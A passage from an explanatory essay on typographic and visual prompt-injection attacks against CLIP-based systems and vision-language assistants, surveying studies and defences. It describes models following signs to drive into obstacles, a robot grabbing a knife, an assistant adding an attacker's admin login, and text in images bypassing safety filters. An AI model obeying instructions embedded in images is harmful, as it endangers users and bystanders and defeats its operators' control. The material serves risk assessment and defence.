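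The results suggest that a shared neuron doesn't make the weakness unavoidable. Suppressing the heads prevents many of the mistakes, even though it leaves every neuron in place and barely changes CLIP's accuracy on ordinary objects. So even if a neuron can respond to a word, the word may not reach it strongly enough to change the answer.

This conclusion applies to vision transformers and may not extend to RN50-x4, the model with the Spider-Man neuron (neuron 244). The neuron comes before that network's only attention layer, so its response to the word "spider" can't depend on attention heads. Suppressing a head in that layer could weaken the neuron's effect for pictures of spiders as well as for the word, unless the head attended mainly to parts of the image with writing.

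In a vision transformer, researchers could test the connection directly by suppressing the text-reading heads and checking whether neurons at the class token stop responding to written names but still respond to photographs. The three studies of heads measured changes in accuracy, not in the responses of individual neurons.

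## Judging the risk in systems built on CLIP

Suppressing the heads that read text prevents some of CLIP's mistakes, but how much harm the remaining ones do depends on the system around the model. A photo app that confuses an apple with an iPod is a nuisance, but a robot that makes the same kind of mistake could pick up a knife. Someone assessing a system can ask these questions in order:

1. **Which encoder is inside?** In the sticky-note tests by Westerhoff and colleagues, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 was right 99.1% of the time with blank notes and 40.1% with handwriting. Three large SigLIP models scored 84% to 87% with handwriting. A product's description may name only its language model, so the assessor may have to ask the supplier.
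2. **Who can put text in front of it?** A camera inside a locked machine carries less risk than a website that accepts uploads from anyone.
3. **Does the task require reading?** If not, the developer can hide or suppress text at little cost.
4. **What happens after an error?** The system might show a bad search result, delete a post or move a robot's arm.
5. **Who checks the answer?** A check helps only if the person has time to make it and isn't relying on the same misleading text.

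### Misreading and obedience

Written words in an image can cause two kinds of failure. The words may make the model misidentify what the image shows, as with the labelled apple, or the model may read them correctly and follow them as instructions. The second failure doesn't require concept neurons. A text-recognition program connected to a language model could fail this way even if neither part has a neuron that responds to both an object and its name.

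Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, demonstrated obedience with a small robotic vehicle. A language model received pictures from the vehicle's camera and chose driving commands. The researchers put a second vehicle in the way, so the correct command was to stop, and then added a printed sign that told the vehicle to go on. The table shows how often the model chose to proceed:

| Model | No sign | Sign on the other vehicle | Sign beside the route |
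|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

In one response, GPT-4o noted that the vehicle could hit something if it moved forward, but still told it to proceed because the sign suggested this was safe. The model had recognised the obstacle, so a better image encoder would not have prevented the mistake. The researchers think GPT-4o was easier to mislead than InternVL because it is better at reading text.

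These rates are for signs the researchers had refined to be effective. In earlier tests, some plain signs failed. The comparison also had no blank or unrelated sign, but a blank sign seems unlikely to make GPT-4o drive into an obstacle.

Some cases fall between the two failures. In a simulation, a drone always chose the safer of two roofs to land on. When researchers put a sign reading "Safe to land" on the other roof, the drone chose that one in 92% of runs. The sign was a false claim, not an order. In another test, the words "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" on a civilian car led the model to identify it as a police car, a mistake a person might also make.

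An assessor can tell the failures apart by asking the model what the object is and, separately, what the writing says. If both answers are right but the system still acts on the writing, the remedy is to set rules about whose instructions it may follow, not to suppress CLIP's text-reading heads.

### Search, moderation and image generation

The answers to the last four questions vary by application. These are typical ones:

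| System | Who can add text | Does it need to read? | Possible result of an error | Usual check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image search | Anyone whose pictures are in the collection | Sometimes | A misleading result | The person searching |
| Moderation | Anyone who uploads a picture | Yes | A harmful picture stays up, or a harmless one disappears | A moderator, for some pictures |
| Image generation | Anyone who supplies a reference picture | Rarely | An unwanted picture | The user |
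| Medical classification | Staff and imaging equipment | No | A wrong or missed diagnosis | A doctor |
| Assistant | The user, or the author of any page or file it opens | Usually | A wrong answer or an unwanted action | The user, if the step is visible |
| Household robot | Residents, visitors and makers of packaging | Sometimes | The robot moves the wrong object | Often nobody |

In image search, a seller could write a popular search term on a product photograph to move it up the results. The person searching can usually ignore a bad result, and removing text from images would make it harder to find a poster by its title. The risk is more serious when searching for people by name, since a name written in an image could bring up the wrong person.

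Moderation is harder because the uploader may want to mislead the system and can try again after each failure. The system also needs to process text, since the harmful part of a picture may be its words. One option is to transcribe the words, remove them from a copy of the picture, check the two separately, and flag the post if either looks harmful. This would stop a harmless word from hiding a harmful picture, but it could miss posts in which the harm comes from combining the words and the picture.

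An assessor of an image generator has to find out whether it uses CLIP's text encoder, its image encoder, or both. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, for example, used the text encoder to process the user's prompt. Typographic attacks don't apply to that encoder, but they become possible when the generator uses the image encoder to process a reference picture, or when CLIP ranks or filters the generated pictures.

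### Medical classification

Medical images often contain dates, measurements and other labels. These could mislead a classifier even without an attacker, much as added words misled the skin-lesion model. The classifier doesn't need this text, so cropping it out or suppressing it is a reasonable precaution.

That precaution doesn't cover written notes that reach an assistant along with the image. *MC-CXR* (2026) tested ten vision-language models on chest X-rays accompanied by misleading context. On average, a misleading preliminary note changed 78.1% of the decisions the models had gotten right from the image alone, and about 85% of the changed answers matched the note. Misleading earlier reports changed 60.9%, and misleading reasons given for the scan changed 45.6%.

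Misleading images also changed answers, but only 17.6% of those changes were towards the label the images implied, compared with 74.6% for misleading text. The text was in notes accompanying the X-ray, not in the X-ray itself, so the figures don't measure typographic attacks. They do show a weakness in the usual check by a doctor, because a doctor who has read the same mistaken note is not an independent reviewer.

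### Vision-language assistants

Assistants make fewer mistakes with sticky notes than CLIP does on its own, but that is an easy test for them. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, tested four models on three collections of misleading text:

| Model | Real handwriting | Text planned to fit the scene | Misleading text written by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1% | 86.8% | 54.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 92.9% | 72.3% | 11.3% |
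| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.7% | 71.9% | 17.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.7% | 59.3% | 4.5% |

The collections use different questions, so the added text may not explain all of the difference between columns. But on a sample of 600 images from the three collections, adding the text lowered the average score of LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL from 88.9% to 57.1%. A supplier who reports only the sticky-note result could therefore make an assistant look much safer than it is.

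Newer open models still make many mistakes on RIO-Bench, whose images contain misleading text. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* reports 70.1% accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B, 58.2% for InternVL3.5-8B and 48.2% for Gemma 3 12B. A larger model is not always safer, since Qwen3-VL-30B scored 65.0%, lower than the 8B version. Some errors may come from difficult questions rather than the misleading text.

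An assistant that can write files or run programs can also do harm by following instructions hidden in an image. IT-Online's *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security vendor DeepKeep. A developer asked for a basic information page on a website, and the hidden instructions led the model to add a login system with administrator access for an attacker. DeepKeep says GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 were susceptible. The article gives no success rates, and DeepKeep has a commercial interest in the problem.

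The risk also depends on the software around the model. Ferra.ru's *Исследователи спрятали вредоносные инструкции для ИИ в обычной картинке*, a Russian news report on instructions hidden in an image, attributes the outcome more to the tool than to the model inside it. Some tools followed the instructions and others refused. An assessor should therefore test the finished product with the permissions it will have in use.

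Text in images can also defeat assistants' safety filters, as *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) found with four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### A household robot that fetches the wrong thing

In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) studied what happens when a misreading leads to a physical action. They used Habitat, a simulator of furnished homes, and the HomeRobot benchmark. In each episode, a robot has to find a named object, pick it up, carry it to a given place and put it down.

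The standard HomeRobot agent recognises objects with a detector called DETIC, which the researchers say is not vulnerable to written words. They therefore added CLIP to represent other robots that depend on it. DETIC still outlined each object, but CLIP compared a cropped picture of the object with the name of the goal. If the best match reached a similarity of 0.28, CLIP's label replaced DETIC's, and the robot stored it in a three-dimensional map of the home, where it stayed after the object left the robot's view.

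For the attack, the researchers left the real object in place and put one sticker with its name on a flat surface. The sticker was on the robot's expected route, closer to the start than the real object, and faced the robot at a height its camera could see. An attack succeeded if the robot picked up anything other than the goal.

The robot was not very capable even without the sticker. Of the 1,199 episodes, it completed 10 and failed only at the final placement in another 49. In 860 episodes it never found the object. Iranmanesh and Liu kept only the 59 episodes in which a wrong pick could reasonably count as an effect of the sticker:

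| Result without the sticker | Episodes | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 10 | 7 (70.0%) |
| Failed only at final placement | 49 | 33 (67.3%) |
| Total | 59 | 40 (67.8%) |

In 37 of the 40 successful attacks, the robot picked up the sticker. In the other three, it picked up a knife in front of a partly hidden sticker, because the cropped picture of the knife included the sticker's writing. The robot delivered the wrong item to its destination in seven of the 40 attacks. In the other 33, it carried the item there but failed to put it down, as it had also done without the sticker.

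The attack failed in 19 episodes because the sticker's similarity never reached the threshold. The researchers attribute this to the viewing angle, objects in the way or poor crops.

Raising the threshold would not solve the problem. Real goal objects scored only 0.28 to 0.30, so a higher threshold would soon exclude them too. In OpenAI's CLIP, pictures of words matched with the same words as captions score slightly higher than that on average, so a clearly visible sticker can probably score at least as high as the object.

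The 67.8% figure is weak evidence of how often such attacks would work in real homes. It comes from 59 episodes, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 78% if they were a random sample, but they are a selected 5% of the total. The researchers placed the stickers to be as visible as possible, although they describe the viewing conditions as uncontrolled. They report no control with a blank sticker or an unrelated word. The simulator lets the robot grasp anything close enough, while a real gripper might fail to lift a flat sticker. The researchers also misled EmbCLIP, an existing navigation agent that uses CLIP, but don't report how often the attack succeeded.

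Iranmanesh and Liu propose three defences, which they did not test:

- **Several views.** The robot stores a label only after confirming it from different angles or distances. This would catch a brief mistake, but a sticker that is readable from every angle would pass.
- **Text detection.** The robot treats any crop that contains printed text as untrusted until another check confirms the label. Ordinary packaging would also trigger this check, which could slow the robot down.
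- **A new check before grasping.** The robot classifies the object again just before picking it up. This could prevent the knife mistakes if the new crop left out the sticker. It would probably not help in the other 37 cases, because the sticker was still in view and CLIP could make the same mistake twice.

The researchers also note that the robot never compared CLIP's label with the object's shape. A depth camera could show that a supposed cup is flat. The robot could also stop and ask when CLIP and DETIC disagree, but it would have to ask often if DETIC is frequently wrong.

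### Demonstrations and documented incidents

The attacks described so far took place in laboratories, simulators or controlled demonstrations. A search of news from 2026 found no documented incident of someone using words in a picture to deceive a deployed CLIP-based system. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because outsiders are unlikely to notice when a moderation system misses a picture.

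People have tried to manipulate language models with text hidden in documents. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* describes 18 academic manuscripts with hidden instructions to AI reviewers, some of which demanded a positive review. A study of 196,682 résumés found hidden instructions in about 1% of them. In July 2026, a man suing a surgery group in Connecticut filed a motion that contained instructions to AI models in tiny white type, and was later sanctioned.

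These cases show that people will try to influence automated decisions when they have something to gain, so anyone assessing a system that screens images of documents should expect similar attempts. However, the cases depend on a model obeying instructions and do not involve CLIP's image encoder. The presence of an instruction also doesn't show that any model followed it.

### Safeguards around the model

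Developers who can't change the image encoder can change the picture before it reaches the model. In the 600-image sample, Lu and colleagues found that altering the look of the misleading text, such as by changing the font or blurring it mildly, raised accuracy only from 57.1% to 64.6%. Removing the text or changing its meaning raised accuracy to 86.6%. Blurring protected CLIP much better in earlier tests, probably because it made the words unreadable.

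Removing text also removes information that users need. The QuISE method tries to avoid this loss as follows:

1. The assistant reads the text in the picture, and a text-recognition program locates it.
2. The assistant selects the text that might affect its answer to the user's question.
3. The system makes two copies of the picture and replaces that text with different irrelevant words in each.
4. If the assistant gives the same valid answer for both copies, the system uses it. Otherwise, it keeps the answer for the original picture.

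Suppose someone asks for the colour of a cloth with a misleading label. Both edited copies should give the true colour. If they ask what a sign says, the copies will probably give different answers, and the system will keep the original answer.

QuISE corrected 67.9% to 75.0% of the errors that the attacks caused. It introduced errors in 0.5% to 1.1% of the answers that were right despite the attack. On 9,006 ordinary recognition questions that required no reading, it introduced no errors.

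QuISE lowered scores much more when the task required reading. Qwen2.5-VL kept only about 80% of its original score on questions about text in unaltered pictures, and 40% when QuISE used one edited copy instead of two. Deleting the selected text protected against attacks slightly better than QuISE, by 0.9 to 2.5 points, but preserved 37 to 42 percentage points less of the reading score. QuISE also requires several extra calls to the model for each edited picture, and it offers little protection against false text that the user has asked the assistant to read, such as a fake price tag.

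Telling the assistant to look for suspicious text is easier but much less effective. It corrected only 18.8% to 29.2% of the errors in the same tests and slightly lowered GPT-4.1-mini's overall accuracy.

Text detection can also fail. IT-Online reports that DeepKeep disguised writing so that text-recognition scans missed it but the assistants could still read it. An image that passes a scan may therefore still contain text that the model can read.

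A system can accept instructions only from approved people if it can identify all of them, such as the members of a household. Burbano and colleagues point out that a self-driving car on a public road can't authenticate everyone it encounters. It may also need to obey a road worker holding a sign, so ignoring all writing could cause accidents.

A second sensor can help if the false words don't affect it. A distance sensor would detect the obstacle in the vehicle experiment whatever was written on the sign. However, GPT-4o had already recognised the danger, so the sensor would have to be able to override the language model and stop the vehicle. It would add hardware and probably some unnecessary stops, and it could not detect whether the lettering on a police car was genuine. Neither robot study tested this safeguard.

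Human confirmation can also miss problems, because a person and a model may read different words in the same image. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) made 300 images, each with one text in sharp outlines over another in soft shading. Ten people and six models read them at two sizes. The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

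| Image size | Text | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 × 512 pixels | Outlined | 99.7% | 80.3–99.7% |
| 512 × 512 pixels | Shaded | 96.3% | 0–1.0% |
| 64 × 64 pixels | Outlined | 0% | 0% |
| 64 × 64 pixels | Shaded | 98.7% | 93.7–100% |

Even when the prompt explained that there were two texts, the models almost never read the shaded one at the larger size. A reviewer who sees only a thumbnail could therefore approve one message while the model reads another in the full image. The study used a single style of lettering and tested only transcription, so it doesn't show how often this would lead to a bad decision. Still, the result is a good reason to show reviewers the image at the size the model received, with the model's transcription of any text.

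Reviewers also need time to intervene. A household robot that asked before every action would be tiresome, and people may start approving requests without looking. It makes more sense to require confirmation only for actions that are dangerous or hard to undo, such as handing someone a knife or giving a new account administrator access.

### OpenAI's release of larger models

When OpenAI announced the multimodal neurons in March 2021, it wrote that it was "still determining if and how" to release large versions of CLIP. It said this at the end of a discussion of harmful associations, so typographic attacks were probably not its only concern. Meanwhile, it released the weights of two convolutional models, RN50-x4 and RN101, to help outside researchers study them.

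OpenAI later released larger models, including ViT-L/14 and a version that takes higher-resolution images. Westerhoff and colleagues tested both, and handwriting misled RN50-x4 at least as often as either. Holding back the larger models would therefore not have kept the public from getting a model with this weakness.

The larger models may still have increased the overall risk, since more capable encoders are useful in more products, such as LLaVA. But public weights let outsiders look for the causes of the models' mistakes and test fixes. Researchers have traced typographic attacks to particular attention heads, which they could not have done from the model's answers alone.
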